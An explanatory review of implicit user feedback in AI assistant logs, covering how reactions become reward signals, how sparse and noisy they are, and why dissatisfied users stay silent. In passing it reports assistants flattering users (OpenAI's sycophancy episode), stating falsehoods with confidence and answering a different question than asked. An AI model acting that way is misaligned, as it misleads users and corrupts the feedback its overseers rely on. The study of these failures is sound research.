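# Noise, Sparsity and Selection Bias in Implicit Conversational Feedback

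## What is implicit feedback, and how does a user's reaction become training data?

Implicit conversational feedback is anything a person says or does while talking to an AI assistant, without being asked for a rating, that suggests they are satisfied or dissatisfied. People rephrase a request, complain, say thank you, copy an answer or leave. Companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT store these conversations, and researchers search the stored text for reactions that can help them compare models and train new ones. These reactions cost little to collect because users produce them anyway, but they are hard to use. Most messages contain no clear reaction, a reaction may concern something other than the reply before it, and cases with a reaction differ systematically from cases without one.

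An invented conversation shows the difficulty. A man pastes a soup recipe for six into an assistant and asks for a version for two. The assistant lists quantities in cups. He writes, "For two people, in grams please." The new list is in grams and includes three onions, and he answers, "No, one onion, not three." The assistant changes the list. He writes "thanks, great" and asks how long the soup should simmer. The assistant answers forty minutes, and he sends no further messages.

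His second message repeats "for two people", which suggests that the first list got the portions wrong. But he had not mentioned grams before, so he may only have remembered that he owns a kitchen scale. His correction about the onions looks clearer but is also ambiguous. If the original recipe had three onions, the assistant forgot to divide. If it had nine, the assistant divided correctly, and the man misread the recipe or dislikes onions. His thanks may be for the whole list, for the one repair, or simply good manners before the next question. When he stops writing, he may be cooking happily, or he may have decided that forty minutes sounds wrong and opened a cookbook.

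### Implicit and explicit

All four of the man's reactions are implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives through a feature made for it, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a choice between two replies. Another example is the "Love" button in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes a model that predicts how often users will press it. The distinction depends only on the channel, so even a reaction as plain as "That's wrong" is implicit when the user types it into the conversation unasked.

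The literature does not use "explicit" and "implicit" feedback consistently. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call a typed "that's wrong" explicit, since the user says it outright, and keep "implicit" for cases such as a user who moves on to the next question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same categories but call them implicit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use "implicit" for behaviour (clicks, copies and skips). *TRACE* (2026), which presents a system for finding out why AI agents fail, counts an abruptly abandoned session as explicit and a rephrased question as implicit. A figure for "explicit feedback" in one of these works may therefore include what another calls implicit.

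### Five kinds of reaction

Most research on typed reactions uses a scheme that Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Dominic Petrak and others. The scheme has one positive category and four negative ones.

| Type | What the user does | Sample phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the reply was good, or thanks the model | "Thank you!" |
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the last request again, in the same or other words | "Actually, I wanted..." |
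| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and adds nothing more | "That's incorrect" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains what was wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something that the reply should have contained | "Was it like that?" |

The man's onion message is a correction, his "thanks, great" is positive, and his message about grams probably counts as a rephrasing. His question about simmering is a new request, and the scheme doesn't cover it.

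The negative types are separated for practical reasons. A developer can learn from a correction what a better reply would have looked like, whereas a bare "that's incorrect" only marks a reply as bad. When a user rephrases a request and the second reply is better than the first, the two replies form a comparison that can be used for training. Requests for clarification fit poorly among the negative types, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge, because a user who asks for more detail is often indicating that the model was on the right track.

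Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dropped "Ignore and Continue", Petrak's category for a user who passes over an error and carries on. They dropped it because the category makes sense only where somebody has already marked the error in the model's reply, and conversation logs have no such marks. Their scheme therefore doesn't cover errors that users ignore. The extraction prompt in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) still has the same five labels.

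### The two public logs

A deployment log is a record of conversations between real users and a released model. Large companies keep their logs private, so most published research uses two public collections. Researchers assembled both for general purposes, and neither records whether users were satisfied.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* so that researchers outside AI companies could see how the public uses chatbots. They put two free chatbots on the web, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree, in two separate steps, to the collection and release of their conversations. The first full release holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A larger one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes, covers several later OpenAI models. Its users talked to one model at a time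 and gave no ratings.

Free access without an account attracts particular kinds of users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat users may be poorer than other ChatGPT users, live in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or have come to push the model towards prohibited content. The log identifies people only by a hashed IP address, so one person can appear as several users, and people sharing a network can appear as one. The later months also contain huge spikes in traffic, much of which does not look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024.

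LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people went to try out models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to a single model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models of their choice, and the site drew them back by publishing rankings. The team wanted a large and varied body of real requests for studying how people use these models, for training them and for building tests. It collected some votes on which reply was better but left them out of this release. By its own account most visitors were hobbyists and researchers curious about the newest systems. (Liu and colleagues describe the log as consisting of two-answer comparisons, which is too narrow, since the single-model chats are in it as well.)

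This difference in purpose affects how to interpret a reaction. Someone who tells a model "you're wrong" on a testing site may be checking whether it will abandon a correct answer. The same words in WildChat are more likely to come from someone who needs the answer, though neither log contains enough information to be sure about a given message. The age of the data is also a problem, because today's assistants make fewer of the mistakes that provoked many of those complaints. The models in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, and even the newest WildChat conversations are from mid-2025.

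### From a log to a trained assistant

Developers usually use reactions to train a reward model, which learns to predict how much people would approve of a reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic procedure. Earlier researchers had used it for narrower tasks such as summarising text, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to apply it to many kinds of request. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained a language model to imitate these answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same request, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered more requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

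The usual rule for learning from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every reply a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. This method depends on contractors judging every reply the team shows them, which users don't do. A log typically contains one reply to each request, and perhaps a reaction.

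In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) turn user reactions into training data without comparisons. They split WildChat into units, each containing the conversation so far, a request, the reply, and the user's next message. A large language model sorts the next message into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The team reclassifies some neutral cases as positive, discards the rest, and numbers the remaining levels from 1 to 4.

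The reward model sees the conversation, the request and the reply, without the user's next message, and learns to predict the number $y$. It does so by estimating three probabilities, that $y$ exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2 and that it exceeds 3. The score is one plus their sum:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If the estimates for a reply are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reply scores 2.7, which falls between the scores for an error correction and positive engagement. The model can then score replies that no user has seen. To train an assistant, the team has it write alternative replies to a request, uses the scores to pick a better and a worse one, and adjusts the assistant towards the better one. Any distortion in the original reactions carries over, and it now affects requests that no user commented on.

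Some teams do without the separate reward model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained language models directly on replies that users had praised. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model classify users' reactions to its earlier actions, then retrained it on the result. The cycle can also run on a live product. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, turns its customers' responses into reward signals and ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). The company tracks whether the model's edits stay in the customer's code and whether the customer sends a "dissatisfied follow-up".

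### Five steps from experience to signal

Whichever route the developers choose, a bad reply changes the assistant only if five things happen. The user has to notice the problem and then say or do something about it. A detector, usually another language model, has to classify the reaction correctly. Somebody has to link the reaction to the right reply and the right cause, and training has to give it a fair weight. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so even a perfect detector cannot pick up a problem that the user never responded to.

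Suppose forty minutes is far too long for the man's soup. If he has never made it before, he has no reason to object and may well thank the assistant. Users can't object to errors they don't notice, so their feedback is biased in favour of errors that look like good answers. Anyone can spot a wrong unit or a missing paragraph, but a wrong fact is visible mostly to people who already know the answer. Users also see problems that are not there, as the man did if his recipe really had nine onions.

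A user who does notice may still write nothing, out of haste or politeness, for example. Silent users therefore include both satisfied and dissatisfied people, in proportions that vary with the task. Wang and colleagues note that people copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they liked it. If developers treat every uncopied reply as a failure, they penalise good conversation. If they keep only the cases with a reaction, they introduce selection bias, the error that arises when cases with feedback differ systematically from those without it. The final reply of a conversation is the extreme case. Chen and colleagues exclude the last action of every interaction because nothing follows it, and that rule would keep the forty-minute answer out of training.

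Detectors misread sarcasm and miss hints, but a less obvious source of error is the instructions researchers give them, because research teams disagree about what a given reaction means. Two detectors that follow their instructions accurately could therefore turn the same log into quite different training data. Peng and colleagues count a related follow-up question as a sign of engagement, which is positive, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues would count many of the same questions as requests for clarification, which are negative. Chen and colleagues' prompt lists simply moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback, while *TRACE* lists an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user gave up. In doubtful cases, Peng and colleagues tell their classifier to default to neutral, while Chen and colleagues tell theirs to lean negative.

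Even a correctly classified complaint may have little to do with the quality of the reply. Peng and colleagues found users reacting angrily when a model had rightly refused a dangerous request, and they added a separate check to remove such cases. Without it, the reward model would learn to penalize refusals. The other half of the problem is credit assignment, or deciding which reply the feedback applies to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define feedback as a response to the model's last reply, which suits the onion message but not a user who discovers at the tenth reply that the second was wrong. Peng and colleagues also apply praise to nearby replies on a similar topic that drew no clear reaction. That is a reasonable guess, but it will sometimes reward a reply that the user merely put up with.

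The last step is weighting. Complaints and praise arrive in unequal numbers, and some people and tasks produce far more reactions than others, so counting every reaction equally gives the most frequent sources more influence over the assistant. Developers adjust for this by hand. In one version of their method, Chen and colleagues give a positive reaction a reward of 1 and a negative one only −0.1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues train on only two of the four negative types, the ones they assume to be strongest. Such choices keep training stable, but they are not estimates of how much each reaction mattered to the person who gave it.

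Developers also have to decide how much weight to give user reactions relative to other signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends using the predicted "Love" rate only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because alone it would mostly reward a positive tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that trained ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting the model's flattery.

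## How much feedback do conversation logs contain, and how well can it be detected?

Estimates of how much feedback a log contains range from well under 1% to nearly 100%. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which studies what stops people from giving chatbots useful feedback, cites a search of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations from WildChat that found feedback in 38,992, just under 4%. Liu and colleagues read a small WildChat sample by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 user messages that came second and 85 of the 86 that came fifth or later. Both results can be right, because the first is a share of conversations found by a search and the second is a share of individual messages read by hand.

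### Sparse compared with what?

The 4% figure is a share of all conversations, including those in which the user sent one message and left, with no chance to react in writing. If, for illustration, 600,000 of the 1.02 million conversations ended after one exchange, the same 38,992 would be about 9% of the rest. A search on this scale also has to rely on software, which misses many reactions.

Liu and colleagues counted only follow-up messages and used the broad scheme of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which a rephrased request or a request for something missing is negative feedback. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which another reader might call the next step of the task.

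Liu and colleagues' sample, 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, matters as much as their definition. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already marked feedback, so every one was known to contain a reaction. The rates found there (43 of 74 second messages, and 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards) therefore don't represent the whole log. The WildChat conversations were picked at random, but all 34 have a second user message, which many conversations lack. The 86 late messages come from at most 29 conversations, so a few persistent users could account for most of them. People who got what they wanted early have also left by the fifth message, and most of those who remain are still trying to get something changed.

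Rating buttons produce much less feedback than the conversations themselves. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives the best available figure for how many replies get a thumb, based on Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Users rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. These ratings were spread over about 120 conversations, or 2%, so the rate is more than three times as high when counted by conversation. Developers at work may press buttons more or less often than the general public, and no comparable figure is available for a consumer assistant.

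*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, reports several feedback signals from one product. In 40,000 sessions, users pressed "dislike" 65 times, while software rules found 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones, or 159 repeats for every dislike. The rules recognise complaints by a fixed list of phrases, so they miss any complaint worded differently. They recognise repeats by similarity to the previous request, so they could mistake a user who asks for descriptions of several products in the same wording for a frustrated one.

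| Signal | Counted per | Frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" button | session | 0.16% | *UXBench* |
| Complaint in a listed phrase | session | about 0.5 per 100 | *UXBench* |
| Thumbs up or down | reply | 0.6% | *Reading Between the Lines* |
| Thumbs up or down | conversation | 2% | *Reading Between the Lines* |
| Feedback found by a large-scale search | conversation | just under 4% | *Feedback by Design* |
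| Repeated request | session | about 26 per 100 | *UXBench* |
| Feedback found by human readers | second user message, WildChat | 88% | Liu and colleagues |
| Feedback found by human readers | fifth or later user message, WildChat | 99% | Liu and colleagues |

A developer needs the feedback rates per conversation to estimate how many training examples a log will yield. The rates per follow-up message are more useful for deciding whether silence after a reply means anything, because they exclude people who had already left the conversation.

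### Complaints in the text, praise on the buttons

The balance of positive and negative feedback also changes with the channel, and typed feedback is mostly negative. Liu and colleagues often found negative feedback in later messages but rarely found positive feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* scored the sentiment of developers' messages in Cider Chat and concluded that developers are more prone to express negative sentiment than positive.

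Ratings lean the other way. For ChatGPT, 86% of explicit feedback is positive, according to Digital Success, a marketing blog summarising OpenAI's usage research.

The most likely explanation is that typed reactions and thumbs ratings benefit users differently. A typed complaint can get a corrected answer within seconds, whereas typed praise gets the user nothing, so typed reactions are mostly complaints. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down brings little immediate benefit, as *UXBench* points out, and the people who bother may be the ones who are pleased. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that raters choose themselves and may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. A company could conclude that most of its users were happy if it looked only at thumbs ratings, or that hardly any were if it looked only at typed reactions.

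OpenAI has a third measure, which covers ordinary conversations and doesn't depend on a complaint or a click. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically classifies a representative sample of conversations, and one of its classifiers uses the user's next message to judge whether an interaction went well. According to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* (2025), by co-author David Deming, GPT-5 classified individual messages with up to ten earlier messages as context. Single messages often contain too little information, and whole conversations can be too long because some people keep one going indefinitely and jump between topics. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that good interactions were four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, up from three times in late 2024.

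How far can one trust that ratio? The researchers checked their classifiers against human judgments of WildChat messages. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the paper, puts the check at only 149 conversations and reports that the human annotators barely agreed with one another about interaction quality, with a kappa of 0.13. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

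$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 80% of interactions good. By chance they would agree on 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and a kappa of 0.13 means that they actually agree on about 72%. With so little human agreement there is hardly a standard against which to check the machine.

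The classifier's labels have some relation to user ratings. Digital Success reports that conversations with a thumbs up were 9.5 times more likely to be classified as "good", but gives no comparison group. If this means that conversations with a thumbs up had 9.5 good interactions for each bad one, compared with four for each bad one among all conversations, then the relation would be real but not very strong.

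A classifier with a constant bias can still show a trend, so the ratio's rise from three to four is more informative than the number four. But the rise may partly reflect changes in what people used ChatGPT for. Digital Success gives a ratio of more than seven for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia requests such as making images. Deming reports that technical help fell over the year from nearly 12% of messages to 5%, which would raise the overall ratio even if replies didn't improve. Multimedia requests also grew, which would lower it. The classifier relies on the user's next message, so it can't count anyone who gave up and left.

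### What detectors find

Annotators agree much more when the question is narrower. Liu and colleagues asked whether a message contained feedback, and if so what kind, rather than whether the user was satisfied. The annotators were the researchers themselves, following written guidelines from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and two of them labelled about 54 of the same conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether there was feedback, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 when they also had to choose among four negative types. Only 5 of 443 messages fell into more than one category. So careful readers can largely agree on what counts as a complaint, even if they can't agree on how the conversation went.

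GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse at the same task. Liu and colleagues gave it whole conversations to label, using either the prompt of Don-Yehiya and colleagues or a new one with worked examples. With the older prompt, 76.0% of the messages it flagged really contained feedback (precision), and it flagged 27.0% of all the messages that contained feedback (recall). With the new prompt, it labelled more messages correctly overall, but precision fell to 61.1% while recall rose to 35.9%.

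In the test of the new prompt, 672 of every 1,000 follow-up messages contained feedback. The detector found 241 of these and missed 431. It also flagged 153 of the 328 messages that contained no feedback, so only about 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Flagging messages at random would have done better, at about 67%.

The same numbers show what would happen in another log. The detector flagged 36% of the messages with feedback and 47% of those without. If these two rates stayed the same, and a share $p$ of the messages in a log contained feedback, the share it flagged would be

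$$0.359\,p + 0.467\,(1-p) = 0.467 - 0.108\,p.$$

The detector would flag fewer messages if the log contained more feedback. In a log where one message in ten contained feedback, it would flag about 456 of every 1,000 messages, and about 36 of those would contain feedback. A team that treated the flagged messages as complaints would train mostly on ordinary requests.

The detector did slightly better in another test from the same study, where it had to separate positive from negative feedback. It found 58% of the negative messages, and 30% of the messages it labeled negative were actually negative. The averages reported for that test imply that only about a quarter of its messages contained any feedback, so a precision of 30% is slightly better than chance. That share also means that the two tests can't have scored the same set of messages in the same way, and neither precision figure should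 be applied to a new log without a new manual check.

When the model was given only a request, a reply and the user's reaction, the new prompt found 69% of the feedback, nearly twice its recall on whole conversations. Some of that gain probably comes from easier cases, since every excerpt was chosen because it ended in feedback. Still, labelling messages one at a time with limited context, as OpenAI did, looks like a sensible precaution.

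A newer model would presumably agree with human readers more often than GPT-4o-mini did. But we would still have to ask users to find out whether the readers agree with them.

### When users supply the labels

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) uses a collection of ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them. It labels a user's message "dissatisfied" if the message directly follows a marked reply, whatever the message says. The English part has 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) carry the label. This percentage can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT disappoints people, because the collection was made to study dissatisfaction.

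The detectors were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly an average precision. Each detector ranks all the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction, and its precision is averaged over the points in the ranking where another message showing dissatisfaction appears. A random ranking scores 17.8% on this data and a perfect one 100%.

The best result came from a small language model that the team had trained on part of the data. It scored 33.1% on the user's message alone and 33.2% when it also saw the user's previous message. GPT-5.1, which the team prompted but did not train, reached about 26% on the user's message alone. The trained models gave probabilities, but the prompt asked GPT-5.1 for a yes or a no, which ranks messages very coarsely and probably lowered its score on this measure.

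GPT-5.1 did worse when it was also given the assistant's reply, scoring about 20%, barely above chance. In one case, the assistant had explained how to build a search function and the user answered with a line of code. GPT-5.1 labeled the apparent change of subject as dissatisfaction, which the user had not reported. *TRACE* treats such changes in much the same way, but this user had only moved on to the next part of the task.

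The small trained model scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's reply, without anything the user wrote afterwards. The gap between that and 33.1% is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the user's reaction gave this model almost no information beyond what was in the reply. But Saito and colleagues split the data by message, so messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets, and the model may have learned to recognise particular conversations that went badly. GPT-5.1 didn't have this advantage, and it did better with the user's message than with the reply.

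Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped a different kind of detector, which looks for unusual messages. One such method improved from 20.0% to 32.8% in English when it had both messages, but this advantage did not appear in the smaller Polish, Spanish and Japanese sets. The dissatisfied messages it caught only with this context averaged 10 words, against 28 for those it caught under every condition that included the user's message. For example, one user wrote "SHORTER" after the assistant had drafted an Instagram bio for a watch shop. The message is hard to interpret by itself, but next to the original request it is plainly a complaint about length, or at least a correction.

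Other messages would mislead almost any reader. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got them, and replied "5 more", but had marked the list as dissatisfying. An annotator would probably take the reply as a sign that the user was enjoying the list, and Peng and colleagues' rules would probably class it as positive because they count a related follow-up as engagement.

User and annotator labels differ because annotators judge what a message expresses, while users report whether the reply gave them what they wanted. That depends on a purpose that may never appear in the text, so two annotators can agree closely and both be wrong about the user. A kappa of 0.70 between annotators is therefore no evidence that their labels match the user's experience. Saito and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which outsiders' judgments of emotion often failed to match what speakers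 reported. Their own data contain nearly identical messages that one user labelled dissatisfied and another did not. No detector that sees only the text can get both right, so the highest possible accuracy on this test is some way below 100%, though nobody knows how far.

Self-reports also have limits. A user who didn't notice a wrong fact won't mark the reply as dissatisfying, and the label doesn't record how much a disappointing reply mattered. Self-reports are still the better standard for estimating satisfaction, but an annotator's label may be more useful for finding replies that a developer can fix, because users who complain in a message usually also name something to change.

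Both kinds of label require a follow-up message from the user. Before testing, Saito and colleagues had to discard 50 of the 157 English conversations, nearly a third, because the user stopped writing right after the reply that dissatisfied them.

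## Why do most dissatisfied users say nothing?

When the man with the soup recipe reads "forty minutes" and stops writing, the log looks the same whether he got a right answer, believed a wrong one, or went to check a cookbook. He may also have doubted the time, tasted the soup as it cooked, and come back later to ask about freezing the rest. In the log, he would then look like a satisfied user with another question.

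Only the man with the cookbook and the man who tasted the soup were dissatisfied. Much of the research on silent users instead counts failures that an outsider identified and the user let pass. Some of those users were happy with a wrong answer, so we can't tell from that count alone how often dissatisfied people keep quiet.

### Counting the failures that users let pass

The largest count comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing those the model refused outright and those WildChat's labels mark as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

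Some of these conversations involve long code or several languages, and checking even one properly can take a person considerable research. So the two researchers read a sample, worked out the main types of failure, and supervised AI models that did the labelling. In a trial round, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their labels and revised their guidelines. These two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tagged individual messages with signals, 50 for the assistant, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and 13 for the user, such as a correction, frustration or praise. Finally, Opus 4.6 read only a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

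Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. It classed 49,368 of them (79%) as invisible and 7,632 (12%) as visible. The other 5,557 (9%) were mixed, meaning the user reacted to one problem and let another pass. A developer who searched only for complaints would find about one in five of these conversations.

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight archetypes, three of which are each more common than visible failures. In a "walkaway", the most common, the conversation ends with the request unresolved and the user says nothing about it. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. In a "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. The other five cover conversations that drift off topic, repeat without progress,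 contradict themselves, recover only partly, or fail for no identifiable reason.

The types also vary with the task. Silent mismatches are most typical of creative writing, and visible failures of software development, where users notice when a program doesn't run and many know enough to object.

### What the 79% measures

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so any failure there was invisible by definition. In longer conversations, only 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof's own numbers imply that most of the invisible failures came from one-message conversations, although their paper concludes otherwise. The 13,189 visible and mixed failures must nearly all come from longer conversations. If they make up half of the failures there, those conversations also contain about 13,000 invisible failures. That leaves about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures,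 nearly three quarters, in one-message conversations.

Labeling a walkaway takes the most guesswork. Under the instructions, the annotator looks for an unresolved goal, a last reply that doesn't fully meet the need, and no message after it. The last reply never has a message after it, so the label depends on the annotator's opinion of that reply. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether there was a walkaway, with a kappa of 0.16. When both worked from the report of tags, agreement rose to 91% and kappa to 0.81. The higher figures show only that two models draw the same conclusion from the same summary, not that the conclusion is right. The models agreed less about the tags themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors, 0.55 for missed intentions and 0.20 for unstated assumptions.

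The messages before a conversation ends sometimes help explain why it ended. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of students using ChatGPT, found that short thank-yous often closed a successful exchange, while frustrated messages were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop. *Tell Me When Users Leave* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) found that the type of error and any recent request for information helped predict when people would abandon a chatbot built for a specific task. But a user who leaves after one message gives no such clue.

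The label also groups users together whether or not they noticed the error. The instructions define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, which includes both the man who believed the forty minutes and the man who went to his cookbook. Users who miss an error may be satisfied with the answer. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they were more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals.

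Unusual traffic is another problem. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. They found 4,335 that used variants of one viral template for writing image prompts, with results that often didn't match the request. All of these date from before October 2024, which makes them about a quarter of the sample up to then. The 100,000 conversations are also older than that and probably contain a similar share, so a single template may account for many of the failures. (The invisible share also depends heavily on skill: it was 85.6% among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled.)

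### Would newer models fail as quietly?

The models behind those conversations are now old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-request conversations and had four newer models answer the requests again: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. The three main archetypes were still the most common. They also report that the vast majority of failures remained invisible, but this was unavoidable because no user saw the new replies.

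The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The starting failure rate for one-message conversations may have been higher than 41.7%, because at that rate about 98% of the longer conversations in the full sample would have to have failed to reach the total of 62,557 failures, which is hard to believe. Opus 4.6 also graded its own answers along with those of the other models. Still, a fall this large is unlikely to be an artefact. If fewer than one in ten simple requests now fails, most people who ask one question and leave have probably got what they wanted, which was much less certain in 2023.

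Sonnet 4.6 never went off topic, whereas the original models did so 74 times. Its remaining faults are harder to judge. It went ahead without asking a clarifying question in 434 cases (down from 790) and delivered more than the user asked for in 558 (up from 344). Some users find the extra material useful and others find it tiresome, and an annotator who sees only the request can't tell which kind of user wrote it.

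### When the conversation goes on

An older study, *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021), avoids the problem of the unanswered last reply because it looked only at replies that users had answered. It examined Chirpy Cardinal, a small-talk chatbot that Amazon customers in the United States could speak to through the Alexa voice assistant between December 2019 and June 2020. An annotator who could not see the user's next message found errors in 53 of 100 randomly chosen replies. Users expressed dissatisfaction in their next message after only 8 of those 53 replies (15%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%.

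Some users responded to a mistake by helping the chatbot. One explained that cleaning a room means that "you pick things up and put them away". Nobody needed a correct answer from Chirpy Cardinal, though, and someone using an assistant for work has more reason to object. Chirpy Cardinal was also far weaker than current assistants, and it made mistakes that they rarely make.

Users who had already shown dissatisfaction were more likely to respond to the chatbot's next error with criticism, an offensive remark or a request to stop. They were also more likely to be offensive even when its next reply had no errors. A log may therefore contain an angry reaction to a reply with nothing wrong with it, but no reaction to the earlier reply that caused the dissatisfaction.

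This made the reactions difficult to learn from. See and Manning trained a model to predict, from the conversation and the chatbot's reply, whether the user's next message would express dissatisfaction. Its predictions correlated with the user's existing dissatisfaction (0.26) but hardly at all with errors in the reply (0.02). The model still helped somewhat in choosing between replies. For each of 270 conversations, the team generated 20 possible replies, and an evaluator compared the one with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction with a random alternative. The evaluator preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest. The model probably helped here because all 20 replies followed the same conversation, so the user's earlier mood could not affect the ranking.

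### Asking the users

Researchers have to ask people to learn how often they notice a problem and let it go. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid people to look through their own ChatGPT conversations from the previous 30 days, mark the replies that had dissatisfied them, and point out any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem. After cleaning, the data covered 94 users and 377 replies, all from GPT-3.5. Saito and colleagues later took their test data from this collection.

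Participants made no attempt to fix the problem in 34% of cases. They restated what they wanted in more detail in 38%, repeated the request in 9%, and pointed out or questioned an error in 15%. So most of these dissatisfied users wrote something, but few complained. A message that adds detail often reads like the next step of the task, which may be one reason Saito and colleagues could detect dissatisfaction only slightly better than chance.

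The 34% figure probably underestimates silence. People could only report annoyances they remembered, and small ones are easy to forget. The figure also pools all the reports, which gives more weight to people who reported many disappointments, and they were more likely to act on them. When Kim and colleagues calculated the share for each participant, the average person had let 47% of their disappointments pass.

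| Study | Who judged that something was wrong | What counts as silence | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof, all conversations | AI models | No overt sign in the conversation | 79% |
| Potts and Sudhof, longer conversations | AI models | No overt sign in the conversation | 50% |
| See and Manning | A human annotator | No dissatisfaction in the next message | 85% |
| Kim and colleagues | The users themselves | No attempt to fix the problem | 34% |
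| Kim and colleagues | The users themselves | No message pointing out or querying an error | About 85% |

Only the figures from Kim and colleagues concern people who were certainly dissatisfied.

*Feedback by Design* reports half-hour interviews with 16 people that help to explain why dissatisfied users say nothing. Eleven were experienced users from large technology companies and academic institutions. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, used chatbots mainly for tasks such as getting medical help, clothing recommendations and answers to factual questions.

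The most common first response to a bad reply was to repeat or rephrase the request, which one participant attributed to "sheer laziness". Others added detail or split the task into smaller steps. If that failed, they opened a new chat, tried a different assistant, or accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves. One person stopped giving feedback once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task within 15 to 20 minutes when it wasn't working. Much of this happens outside the log, so a developer who sees a user copy a reply and leave can't tell that the user then rewrote half of it.

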